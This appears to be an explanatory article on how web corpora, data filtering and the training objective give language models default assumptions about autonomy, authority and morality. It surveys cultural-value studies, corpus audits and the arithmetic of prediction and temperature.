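# How Training Data Gives Language Models Assumptions about Autonomy, Authority and Morality

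## What a built-in value assumption is, and how one is detected

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a corpus, a very large body of writing that comes mostly from the web. People ask these models for facts, but also for advice about careers, marriages and quarrels with their parents, and any such advice gives some considerations more weight than others. If the person asking does not say which considerations matter most, the weighting comes from the model's training. Since the early 2020s, researchers in computer science, psychology and philosophy have tried to find out what those weightings are and how training produces them.

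An early attempt to detect value assumptions relied only on a model's summaries. In 2021 the American company OpenAI gave a few academics access to GPT-3, before adding most of the training that makes a model behave like an assistant. Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) posted the first account of how GPT-3 summarized texts from other countries, in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) is the fuller journal version.

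The researchers had ties to ten countries, and each chose passages from the laws, speeches or philosophy of a culture they knew. Every passage expressed a clear moral commitment, often one that most people in the United States do not share. They had GPT-3 summarise each passage, either under the heading "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") or in words fit for a second grader. The team then read the outputs together and judged whether the summaries kept the original values.

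| Source text | Its value | Runs | What the summaries did, as Johnson and colleagues counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law, 1996 | Public safety comes before gun ownership | 6 | 4 kept the value, 1 reversed it, 1 blamed a political party |
| Simone de Beauvoir, *The Second Sex*, 1949 | Criticism of men's wish to dominate women | 9 | 3 kept the criticism, 6 lost or inverted it |
| Angela Merkel, speech on refugees, 2015 | A duty to refugees under the German constitution | 20 | 6 stayed close to it, 10 shifted |
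| French state document on secularism | Secularism unites the nation and protects freedom | 12 | 1 kept this framing |
| UN convention on discrimination against women, 1979 | Men and women have equal rights to decide on children | 8 | 7 kept the value |

The reversed firearms summary contained a warning that the law would lead to "the end of the right to self-defense" and a call for Australians to contact their representatives. In one run, De Beauvoir's irony about male pride became dating advice that women find nice men boring and dangerous men exciting. One version of Merkel's speech became a plain statement in favour of limiting immigration.

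These counts are small, and the researchers chose their examples to illustrate a pattern, not to estimate how common it is. The set included only one American passage for comparison, from a 1964 speech by Malcolm X, and the model badly distorted it too, so some of the drift may just be poor summarising. The label "American" is also partly interpretation, since many Germans have called for limits on immigration. Even the stable result for the UN text is weaker than it looks, because one of the seven summaries counted as faithful reads "The right to an abortion is a human right", and the passage does not mention abortion. Still, the study shows that a model asked only to shorten a text can replace the text's priorities with different ones.

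### The terms

A value assumption is a ranking of moral or social considerations that an answer relies on without stating or defending it. For example, in one run out of six, GPT-3 ranked self-defence above public safety, although nobody had asked it for a view on guns and the law ranked gun ownership below public safety. Value assumptions are easiest to see in default answers, which a model gives when the prompt names no country, culture or value to go by.

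Autonomy and authority matter most in what follows. Autonomy is a person's standing to decide matters of their own life. (For an AI system, it means acting on its own judgement instead of its overseers'.) Authority is the standing of parents, elders, employers, officials or institutions to receive deference or obedience. Individualism and collectivism are opposite ends of a scale, with priority given to personal choice at one end and to duties to family and group at the other. A person's position on this scale does not determine their view on every question of authority, because someone can believe that marriage is entirely the couple's own business and also that employees should do as the manager says.

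Psychologists also use a finer scheme, called moral foundations, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (sometimes called sanctity). Some versions add liberty or divide fairness in two. The scheme is useful here because two people can agree that an act is wrong but disagree about why. For example, one may see harm in it and the other disrespect.

### Where an assumption can enter

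The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the token that actually came next a higher probability, and repeats this across the whole corpus. Nothing in the procedure marks a sentence as a fact, a joke or a moral opinion. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. GPT-3 in 2021 was close to this state. Adding "TL;DR" after a text can get a base model to summarize it, because on the web a summary usually follows those letters. But if the text is a gun law, the model may instead write an angry post about gun confiscation, because such posts also follow gun laws on the web.

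Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers collected by its developer. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better, and developers may add rewards for particular kinds of behaviour. Someone has to write the examples and choose the better answers, so post-training is a second source of values, after pretraining. An observer can't tell from a finished assistant's answers which stage produced them. The GPT-3 summaries point more towards pretraining than most later evidence does, but they are not clear evidence, because OpenAI kept making undocumented changes to the model during the tests. Johnson and colleagues noticed a jump in quality in July 2021.

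### Knowing a value, stating it and acting on it

A language model may accurately describe the values people in a certain country hold, express a value in its survey answers, or give advice that reflects a value. Discussions of model values often miss the differences between these behaviors. An anthropologist, for example, can describe the rules of arranged marriage in detail and still tell a friend to ignore them. Whether a model does one of these things is therefore weak evidence of whether it does the others.

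Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, tested knowledge. They measured how probable a model found two opposed sentences about a named country and took the difference:

score = log P("In the United States abortion is always justifiable") − log P("In the United States abortion is never justifiable")

They averaged this over five pairs of opposed terms and two sentence patterns, then compared the scores with surveys of people in each country. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human answers to one survey had a variance of 0.075, while the models' scores had variances between 0.004 and 0.021. The models therefore made countries look far more alike than they are. But all the models were small and several were years old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. Mohammad Atari, a cultural psychologist, describes a milder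 version of the problem in newer models. He told MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, that models get the moral values of the United States, Belgium or Germany mostly right and those of Egypt and Turkey quite wrong.

A model could know Egyptian norms perfectly and still give an Egyptian user advice that doesn't follow them. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, built an audit around this gap, arguing that a model can give a culturally suitable answer on a questionnaire but not follow it when giving advice.

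### Three ways of detecting an assumption

The oldest method uses survey questions, usually from the World Values Survey, which researchers repeat about every five years with representative samples in many countries, mostly through interviews in people's homes. The seventh round ran from 2017 to 2022. One of its questions asks whether greater respect for authority, as a possible change in our way of life, would be a good thing, a bad thing, or something the respondent doesn't mind. In the American data file, which IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) catalogues, 55.4% of the 2,596 people chose "good thing", 31.9% "don't mind" and 12.1% "bad thing". These percentages come from raw counts and are not population estimates, but they give some reason not to equate "American values" with individualism.

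Surveys can also measure autonomy and authority on a single scale. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values* describes one such measure, the Autonomy Index, which is based on the qualities people consider especially important for children to learn at home. Obedience and religious faith count towards one end of the scale, and independence and determination count towards the other.

To test a model, a researcher gives it the same question and options, usually many times, and compares its answers with those of people in each country. The advantage is that tens of thousands of people have already answered. But hardly anyone asks a chatbot whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, and small changes in wording can change which option a model chooses.

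Rated vignettes come closer to measuring moral judgement. Each is a one-sentence scene in which somebody violates a single moral foundation, and the respondent rates how wrong it is from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, a study that used a Polish version, illustrates violations of authority with an employee who tries to undermine all of the boss's ideas in front of others, and violations of liberty with a man who forbids his wife to wear clothes he has not approved. A model that rates the second scene much more harshly than the first gives liberty more weight than deference, at least in those two cases. The items also depend on culture. In the original loyalty scene, an American ambassador mocks Americans in Great Britain, and the Polish version had to change him to a Polish ambassador in Germany.

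An open dilemma requires the model to give advice. In one that Jeripity Venkata wrote, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad that would transform their future. Their ageing parents are struggling but claim they will be fine, and the community considers it the eldest's duty to stay. The prompt ends, "What should I do?" This method resembles real use more than either of the others, but the free-text answers have to be scored. Venkata's audit used two other language models to score them, and those models may share the assumptions under study.

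### Every result is a distance

None of these tests has a value-neutral answer to measure from. Advice to take the job abroad puts the eldest child's prospects first, and advice to stay puts the parents first. "Only you can decide" also favors a side, because it gives the decision to the individual, and the child and the community disagree about whether it belongs there. Even a bare list of considerations includes some and leaves out others. Researchers therefore choose a human baseline and report how far the model's answers are from it.

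The choice of baseline can change the finding. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) compared five models' survey answers with two standards. The first was the values of WEIRD countries (Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic). Psychologists introduced this term in 2010 for the societies that supply most of their research subjects. The second was human rights, as defined by the Universal Declaration and three regional charters. An answer can be close to a charter but far from what most people in a country believe, or the reverse. Measurement cannot settle which of these distances counts as a fault, because that is a moral question.

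National averages have their own problems. In a 2019 poll that Johnson and colleagues cite, 47% of Americans put the right to own guns ahead of controlling them. The figure was 81% among Republicans and 21% among Democrats, so the average describes neither party. Averages also change over time. King's College London (2023) reported that half of Britons in 1998 thought obedience especially important in children, a share that later fell to 11%. A model's answer could therefore go from typical to unusual even if it stayed the same.

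Audits can also contain simple mistakes. The individualism audit subtracts a national survey average from the score of each piece of advice. For its two marriage dilemmas, it takes that average from question 45, which it labels as attitudes to divorce, but in the survey's data file question 45 is about respect for authority.

### The first large survey comparison

Most later work on survey answers builds on *Which Humans?* by Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023). The title is a response to the claim, common by then, that language models gave "human-like" answers. The researchers gave the World Values Survey to one of OpenAI's GPT models and sampled 1,000 responses to each question. They then compared the results on 262 variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations, treating GPT as one more country.

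GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away. Across the 49 nations with the necessary data, the similarity between GPT's answers and a nation's average human answers fell as the nation's cultural distance from the United States grew, with a correlation of −0.70. However, GPT was an outlier from all the human populations on two of the main dimensions along which countries differ, so it was not a typical Western respondent even though it was closest to Western countries.

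Atari and colleagues considered WEIRD training data the "most likely" cause, but they did not test it. Similarity to GPT also rose with national wealth, human development and internet access. This fits their explanation, but the people who rate answers in post-training could produce a similar pattern. Atari told MacAndrew that the results were largely the same with newer models and with the questions in Spanish. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) questioned a multilingual model in several languages and also found its moral judgements closest to those of people in WEIRD countries.

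## Whose writing enters the training text and what filtering removes

Atari and colleagues could not inspect GPT's training data, but researchers can inspect the corpora used to train open models. These corpora show how web pages get into the training data and which pages are removed.

### The crawl

Most large text corpora begin with Common Crawl, an American nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. It publishes a new crawl of more than two billion pages about once a month. According to the nonprofit, a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

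The crawler can't visit the whole web, so it ranks addresses, partly by harmonic centrality. A site's harmonic centrality is the sum of 1/d over all other sites, where d is the number of links on the shortest path from the other site to it. A newspaper that thousands of sites link to directly scores high and gets priority over a village association's page with one incoming link, which may never enter the crawl. Site owners can also keep the crawler out with a file called robots.txt. Advice that people give each other in person or in private messages never reaches the crawler.

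Country domains give a rough idea of where the pages come from. In Common Crawl's 2026 figures, European domains such as .de and .pl account for 29.7% of pages, Asian ones for 8.9%, South American ones for 3.0% and African ones for 0.6%. Another 45% fall under .com or .net, which sites anywhere can use, so these figures don't show how much of the text is American.

*The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that English made up 40.6% of Common Crawl's HTML pages in July 2026, compared with 1.3% for Turkish and 0.7% each for Persian and Arabic. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares each language's share of pages with its share of speakers. English had 42.1% of pages and 18.5% of speakers, Chinese 5.6% and 14.3%, and Arabic 0.7% and 4.1%. Czech, with about ten million speakers, has a slightly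 larger share of pages than Indonesian, which has roughly twenty times as many speakers. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data had always leaned towards English and asked speakers of other languages to suggest web addresses to crawl.

Language shares are only a rough guide to whose values a corpus contains, because some of its English comes from outside the United States and Britain. Tagalog, a major language of the Philippines, makes up only 0.010% of the crawl, and *M-GATE* (2026) attributes this to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet. Some of the English in a corpus therefore comes from Filipinos.

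### Language labels, duplicates and blocklists

Corpus builders then filter the crawl. Hugging Face's FineWeb, an open English corpus of 15 trillion tokens, is a typical case, and *GneissWeb* (2025) lists its steps. Software drops addresses on a list of adult sites, scores each page on how likely it is to be in English, and keeps those that score at least 0.65. Further rules drop pages with too much repeated text, pages where 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation, and pages where at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters. Articles and essays should pass easily, while song lyrics, chat logs and pages that mix English with another language are more likely to fail.

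Software that labels web pages by language is unreliable for smaller languages. Common Crawl (2026) and its partners built a test from web text in 109 language varieties, which volunteers labelled by hand. The best of eight popular systems reached an F1 score of 60 out of 100. To get a high F1 score, a system must find most of a language's text and rarely give that language's label to other text. When software mislabels a page in a small language, the page either gets dropped or ends up in another language's corpus.

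Where a language has little web text, a few publishers can supply much of it. In FineWeb-2, which covers languages other than English, state media outlets account for 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 5.3% of Arabic pages but only 0.2% of Chinese ones, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). (Waight and colleagues have also traced Chinese state-coordinated media in CulturaX, another open corpus.)

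Deduplication keeps one page from each group of identical or nearly identical texts, so a press release that 300 sites carry counts once or a few times. This shrinks the share of the training text that comes from organisations whose text other sites copy word for word, and raises the share from people who write their own. But it doesn't remove repeated opinions. If a thousand bloggers each argue in their own words that adults owe their parents no explanation, deduplication keeps all thousand posts.

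Google built the C4 corpus from one crawl in 2019, using a blocklist of mostly sexual vocabulary to remove any page that contained a listed word, whatever the context. C4 also exists in a version without the blocklist, so the two can be compared. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues searched both versions for African American Language, the variety of English that many African Americans speak. By their counts, the blocklist cut the whole corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, or about 8%, but it cut the documents that a classifier labelled as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, or 37%. Dodge and colleagues had reported the same tendency in 2021.

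The 37% figure calls for some caution because native speakers who checked a sample of the labelled documents found features of the variety in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names, so part of the loss is pages about hip-hop rather than pages by African American writers.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested the same list and three other filters on English sentences from Common Crawl. The list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people (people who are not transgender). These rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they are far higher than the rates for ordinary web text. A list of slurs flagged the cisgender sentences slightly more often, at 5.7% against 3.5%. Two linguistics students judged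 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers picked many of those sentences because the filters disagreed on them, so 88.5% is not the filters' usual error rate.

### What a quality classifier learns to imitate

A blocklist removes text that somebody considers bad, whereas a quality classifier keeps text that resembles examples the developer has judged to be good. The developer collects two sets of documents, labels one high quality and the other low quality, and trains a small model to tell them apart. The model then scores every page in the crawl, and the developer keeps the pages above a cut-off. For the classifiers in *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), each set had 50,000 documents, and the low-quality set was a random sample of Common Crawl, so an average web page counted as low quality by definition.

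Quality classifiers have often been trained with Wikipedia as the example of good text. An encyclopedia entry has an impersonal voice and a standard layout. A woman's account of why she moved home to care for her father has neither, so such a classifier is likely to score it lower, even if it is honest and well written. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 finding by Gururangan and colleagues that classifiers using Wikipedia and OpenWebText (a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to) as their models of quality favoured text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. It also cites Lucy and colleagues (2024) for the broader point that quality filters often exclude whole communities and topics.

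Many newer classifiers instead learn to predict grades given by a language model. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded sample pages for educational quality, and a classifier was trained to predict those grades. Keeping only pages that score at least 3 leaves 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, about 9%, while a cut-off of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had already gone through post-training, so preferences from one model's post-training can influence which text the next model learns from. Such graders can also label mildly rude language as toxic. For example, *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label lines of web text, and it sometimes marked "shut up" as toxic.

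These classifiers also respond to style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) tested the FineWeb-Edu classifier by rephrasing documents in Wikipedia's style. According to Common Crawl's summary, this alone reversed the decision to keep or drop about 7% of documents. Classifiers also filter other corpora, including DCLM and Nemotron-CC, and the training data of models such as Llama 3 and SmolLM3.

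Filtering can greatly reduce the share of African American Language in training text. Deas and colleagues found it in about 0.03% of the FineWeb documents they sampled but in only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, about a thirtieth as much. They also ran 16 filters on comparable texts, and most of the filters were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans than African American Language, particularly in social media posts and song lyrics.

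These audits all measured dialects, places or named groups, and none counted moral views. A filter that selects textbooks over family stories plausibly also changes how often the corpus contains arguments for obeying one's parents. The size of that change is unknown, and so is its direction, since some textbooks teach obedience and many personal blogs recommend leaving home.

### How small differences multiply

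An invented example shows how a filter can shrink a group's share without any rule that mentions the group. Suppose 90% of pages come from group A and 10% from group B, and a quality filter keeps 30% of A's pages and 10% of B's. Out of every 100 pages, 27 of A's and 1 of B's remain:

B's new share = (0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.01 / 0.28 ≈ 3.6%

Before the filter there was 1 page from B for every 9 from A. Afterwards there is 1 for every 27, because the filter keeps B's pages at a third of the rate for A's. A second filter with the same difference leaves 1 for every 81, and B's share drops to 1.2%. Real pipelines have many steps, so even small differences at each step can compound. They can also cancel out, if one filter removes a larger share of A's pages and the next removes a larger share of B's.

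After filtering, developers set mixture weights, which determine how often training draws on each source. Using B's one surviving page three times would bring B back to 10% (3 pages out of 30), but all three copies would come from the same writer, so that person's views on marriage would stand for the whole group's.

Training can also give extra weight to filtered text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) report in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that the open model OLMo 3 was trained on a broad corpus called Dolma 3 for the first 90% of its pretraining computation and on a more heavily filtered corpus, Dolmino 3, for the last 10%. Dolmino 3 makes up about 4% of the two corpora by file size, so its documents had more influence on training than their volume suggests.

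For multilingual models, developers must also choose how much text to take from each language. The data report for the Swiss open model *Apertus* (2025) gives the share of documents by language in FineWeb-2, the dataset its developers started from. Russian had 13.3%, Mandarin Chinese 12.7% and German 9.4%, while Hindi, with hundreds of millions of speakers, had 0.45%, slightly less than Croatian. For 20 languages with plenty of text, including Russian, Arabic and Persian, the developers kept only the top 10% or 33% of documents, as ranked by a quality classifier. At this step, they sampled all the other languages, including Hindi, at random.

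### An audit of political content

Ceron and colleagues measured the political leaning of training documents. They randomly sampled the corpora of three open models whose training data do not overlap, and included two post-training datasets for OLMo 3. Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, labelled each English document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Corpus | Model and stage | Left | Right | Left/right ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
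|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3, preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

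About 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral, and most of those had no political content. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus. On American news articles that people had already classified, the two labelling models identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger. A separate check that used the known leanings of news outlets instead of the classifier showed an imbalance in the same direction in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb.

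To find out whether the models held matching views, the researchers gave them 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, for example that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Each statement came in 72 versions, and the model answered every version 30 times. The answers gave each model a stance between −1 and 1 on eight policy issues. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, labelled the documents on the same issues, and each corpus received a comparable score:

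stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

The last column of the table compares the two sets of scores. The base version of OLMo 3 already matched its corpus closely, and post-training changed the correlation little. This suggests that the political direction of its answers was in place before post-training, although base models answer such questions inconsistently. The post-training data contained less political text than the pretraining data, but that text leaned further left.

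Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations do not establish a cause. Each correlation uses only eight points, one per policy issue. The four pretraining corpora also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances. A model that matches its own corpus would therefore match the other three almost as well, so the result can't show that any model learned its views from its particular training text. Showing that would require changing the corpus and training again.

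The similarity between corpora also limits how much can be attributed to filtering. The Pile and RefinedWeb, the least curated corpora, leaned the same way on every issue as the more filtered Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3, and differed mainly in how strongly they leaned. So filters that cut a dialect's share to a thirtieth may still leave a corpus's overall political direction unchanged. On "law and order", the issue closest to authority, most of the corpora and most of the models leaned only weakly. The models' stances generally favored "liberal society", the issue closest to personal autonomy.

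### National wealth and internet freedom

Nobody outside the company can run such a count on a closed model's training text, so researchers have used national statistics as stand-ins. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) gave 47 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older OpenAI model, and compared its answers with those of people in 64 countries and territories. They also scored each country separately on the five components of WEIRD, using income per person to measure "rich", rather than sorting countries into WEIRD and non-WEIRD.

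All five components correlated with closer agreement between the model and a country's people. But rich countries also tend to be educated and democratic, and once the researchers controlled for this overlap, only wealth and, less strongly, Westernness still predicted agreement (standardised coefficients of −0.47 and −0.32 for distance from the model's answers). Some non-Western populations, including those of East Asia and Russia, were fairly close to the model when the prompt named the country. Comparing Americans with Japanese people would therefore miss much of the problem, because the people the model represents worst live in poorer countries.

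The researchers then asked whether training data could explain the link. They tried three proxies for a country's presence in the corpus: its number of internet users, the percentage of its people online, and its internet freedom. Freedom House rates internet freedom on obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights. Only internet freedom accounted for any of the link, and only for part of it. For wealth, it accounted for less than a third.

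Internet freedom is only an indirect measure of what OpenAI put in its corpus. Freedom House rates Russia's internet as not free, yet Russian is the largest language in FineWeb-2 and Russians were among the better-represented populations. Qi and colleagues point out that a country's freedom rating may also correlate with where companies hire the people who rate answers in post-training. Their study gives good reason to look at wealth as well as Westernness, but it does not establish the cause.

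### What developers disclose

Better evidence would require the corpora themselves, which few developers publish. The makers of OLMo and Pythia do, which is why those models appear in so many audits. Most companies with commercial models do not even disclose how much of their training text is in each language, and *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that proprietary developers have withheld their training composition. Writers on the subject, including an anthropologist in The Jakarta Post, still often quote the figure for Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English. Meta released that model in 2023, and the figure is little guide to current ones.

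Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Under the European Commission's template, providers must name large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most scraped text. They must also describe in general terms the languages covered and any licensed, user and synthetic data. They do not have to disclose how heavily they weighted each source or which examples they used to train a quality classifier. A company can therefore comply by reporting that it used Common Crawl, without revealing which pages its filters kept.

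## How prediction turns common views into default answers

Pretraining pushes a model to reproduce how often each view appears in its corpus. This follows from the way the training procedure scores predictions. For every token, it looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and it computes a penalty called the loss:

loss = −log p(next token | preceding text)

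The loss is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training lowers the average loss over the whole corpus.

### From frequencies to probabilities

Suppose a corpus contains many sentences that begin "If your parents dislike your partner, you should", and 70% of them continue with "ignore" and 30% with "obey". If the model gives "ignore" the probability p and "obey" the rest, its average loss on these sentences is:

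average loss = −0.7 × log p − 0.3 × log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if p is 0.5, 0.61 if p is 0.7, and 0.76 if p is 0.9. It is lowest when p is exactly 0.7, the frequency in the text. A model nearly certain of the majority view would do much worse, with a loss of 1.39 at p = 0.99, because its loss would be large every time a writer recommended obedience.

The same arithmetic applies to facts and moral opinions. Nearly all writers agree on the capital of France, so copying how often they give each answer produces the right one. On questions about parents and partners, the same copying produces the balance of opinion among the people who wrote about them. The model has learned how common each piece of advice is without judging whether it is good, but a user who asks what to do receives the likely continuation as a recommendation. Such leanings can exist before post-training,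 as they did on political issues in the base version of OLMo 3.

In real training data, the same opening seldom appears with different endings. A model therefore has to combine what it learns from similar passages, so its probabilities only roughly match the frequencies in the data.

### A mixture of writers

The 70% in this example could come from one group of writers who are divided or from several groups that disagree with each other. As *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) points out, models learn from web text as a single stream without attribution. A model can still pick up a writer's likely background from language, spelling and references, because doing so improves its predictions. Its answer is then, ideally, an average over groups:

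p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer and c is a group of writers. p(c | x) is the probability that text like x comes from group c, and p(y | x, c) is how often that group answers x with y. If nothing in the prompt points to a group, p(c | x) is roughly the group's share of the corpus text on the subject. A group of 200 million people who publish little therefore has little influence on the default answer.

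For an invented example, take a woman whose husband's family asks her to give up her job. Suppose 80% of the relevant text comes from writers of whom 70% would advise her to follow her own wish, and 20% comes from writers of whom 30% would:

p(follow her own wish) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

If she names a country that reverses the two shares, the result is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38.

How the software picks an answer from these probabilities also matters. Most systems have a setting called temperature, T. They raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5 this means squaring the probabilities, so 0.62 rises to 0.62² / (0.62² + 0.38²), or about 0.73.

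| Probability of advice to follow her own wish | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.62 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Country that reverses the shares | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0 |

In the last column, a view found in 38% of the relevant text disappears. Software applies temperature to each token rather than to whole answers, so the effect on real advice is less regular. Audits can have the same problem. Jeripity Venkata ran his advice audit at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token, and one such answer can't show whether it was slightly or much more likely than the alternatives.

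Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, argue that models flatten differences within a group because the loss rewards the more likely text. The arithmetic above doesn't quite support this, since the loss is lowest when the model keeps the minority's 30%. Low temperatures and post-training are other plausible causes, and the models tested included post-trained chat models. Raising the temperature reduced the flattening in their tests but didn't remove it. It is also a crude remedy, because it pushes the probabilities towards an even split whatever the writers thought. At a temperature of 2, for example, the woman's 0.62 becomes 0.56, and higher settings bring it closer to 0.5.

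### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that a model uses everything it can infer from the prompt. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested this assumption with a version of the formula in which the groups are the user's possible countries. They wrote conversations containing clues to one of ten countries, such as a French shop or phone number, and then asked about a picture, for instance what temperature it showed. A good answer uses Fahrenheit for an American and Celsius for a French person. Units are easier to test than moral advice because each country has a known correct answer.

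With one clue, the best models named the user's country about 80% of the time, and with two they were almost always right. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. The gap nearly closed for the strongest model when the researchers told it to work out the user's background before answering.

The defaults weren't consistent with each other either. Without any clue, most models guessed the United States more often than any other country, when they guessed at all, yet they mostly chose metric units. The choice of units also didn't simply follow the frequencies in web text. Miao and colleagues searched large web corpora and found that metric units were more common for distance and temperature, at about 60%, but imperial units were more common for speed, at about 70%.

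Naming a country also changes answers less than it should. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours were in 10 situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings. The differences between societies in the models' estimates averaged 43% to 49% of those in the survey. In terms of the formula, the country's name may shift too little weight to that country's writers, or the model may have learned their views badly, but the researchers could not tell which.

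The researchers also tested the models without naming a society in the prompt. Three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But when these default ratings were compared with people's actual survey answers, Americans ranked between 4th and 24th closest out of 90 societies. The defaults therefore resemble the models' estimates of American views more than the views Americans reported. This second comparison is less certain than the first because the survey samples were mostly students and not nationally representative.

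Earlier results on broad values are similar. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) found that naming a country brought GPT-4 and its successors closer to the local survey answers for 71–81% of countries and territories, but didn't help for the other 19–29%. The reversal in the invented example may be rare in practice. All three models in Jeripity Venkata's audit strongly favoured a woman's own choice in a dilemma about her career after marriage, although nearly all the prompts named a country, used a language other than English, or both.

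### Claims, examples and presuppositions

Values in text are easiest to find and count when they are stated as explicit claims, such as "a wife should put her family first". But most people who ask a model for advice don't ask for a principle. Their questions are more like letters to an advice column, and advice columns convey values through repeated examples. If a thousand columnists tell readers to set limits with their mothers-in-law, a model can learn to give the same advice even if its training data contains no arguments for personal independence.

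A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "She finally stopped letting her mother run her life" treats the mother's influence as a problem and its end as overdue, and the reader has to accept both to follow the story. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, by Gordon and Van Durme, discusses how software could learn ordinary facts from such hints. From "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt", it could learn that people who crash cars often get hurt. The word "but" can also reveal social expectations. "He lives with his parents, but he has a good job" makes sense only to someone who thinks living with one's parents suggests failure. A model that predicts the "but" correctly has learned something about that expectation.

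Presuppositions are hard to audit because a sentence can contain one without expressing an opinion that a classifier would recognise. Even a document that counted as politically neutral in the audit by Ceron and colleagues can contain many assumptions about families.

### What people leave unwritten

Gordon and Van Durme gave the name "reporting bias" to the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared 369,000 times and "was on time" 24,000 times. They explain the mismatch using the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so people rarely mention routine events such as breathing. People also prefer to write about what is interesting.

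Reporting bias probably affects norms that everyone accepts, too. In a town where adult children nearly always take in their ageing parents, few people would write that they ought to. They would write about the daughter who refused and the son who wondered whether he could refuse. Someone who judged the town by its writing would think the duty was in dispute. In a town where old people normally move to care homes, the local newspaper would cover the unusual family that keeps a grandmother at home. Reporting bias can therefore make a society look either more or less individualist than it is. Presuppositions partly offset this bias, because writers rely on accepted norms even when they don't state them.

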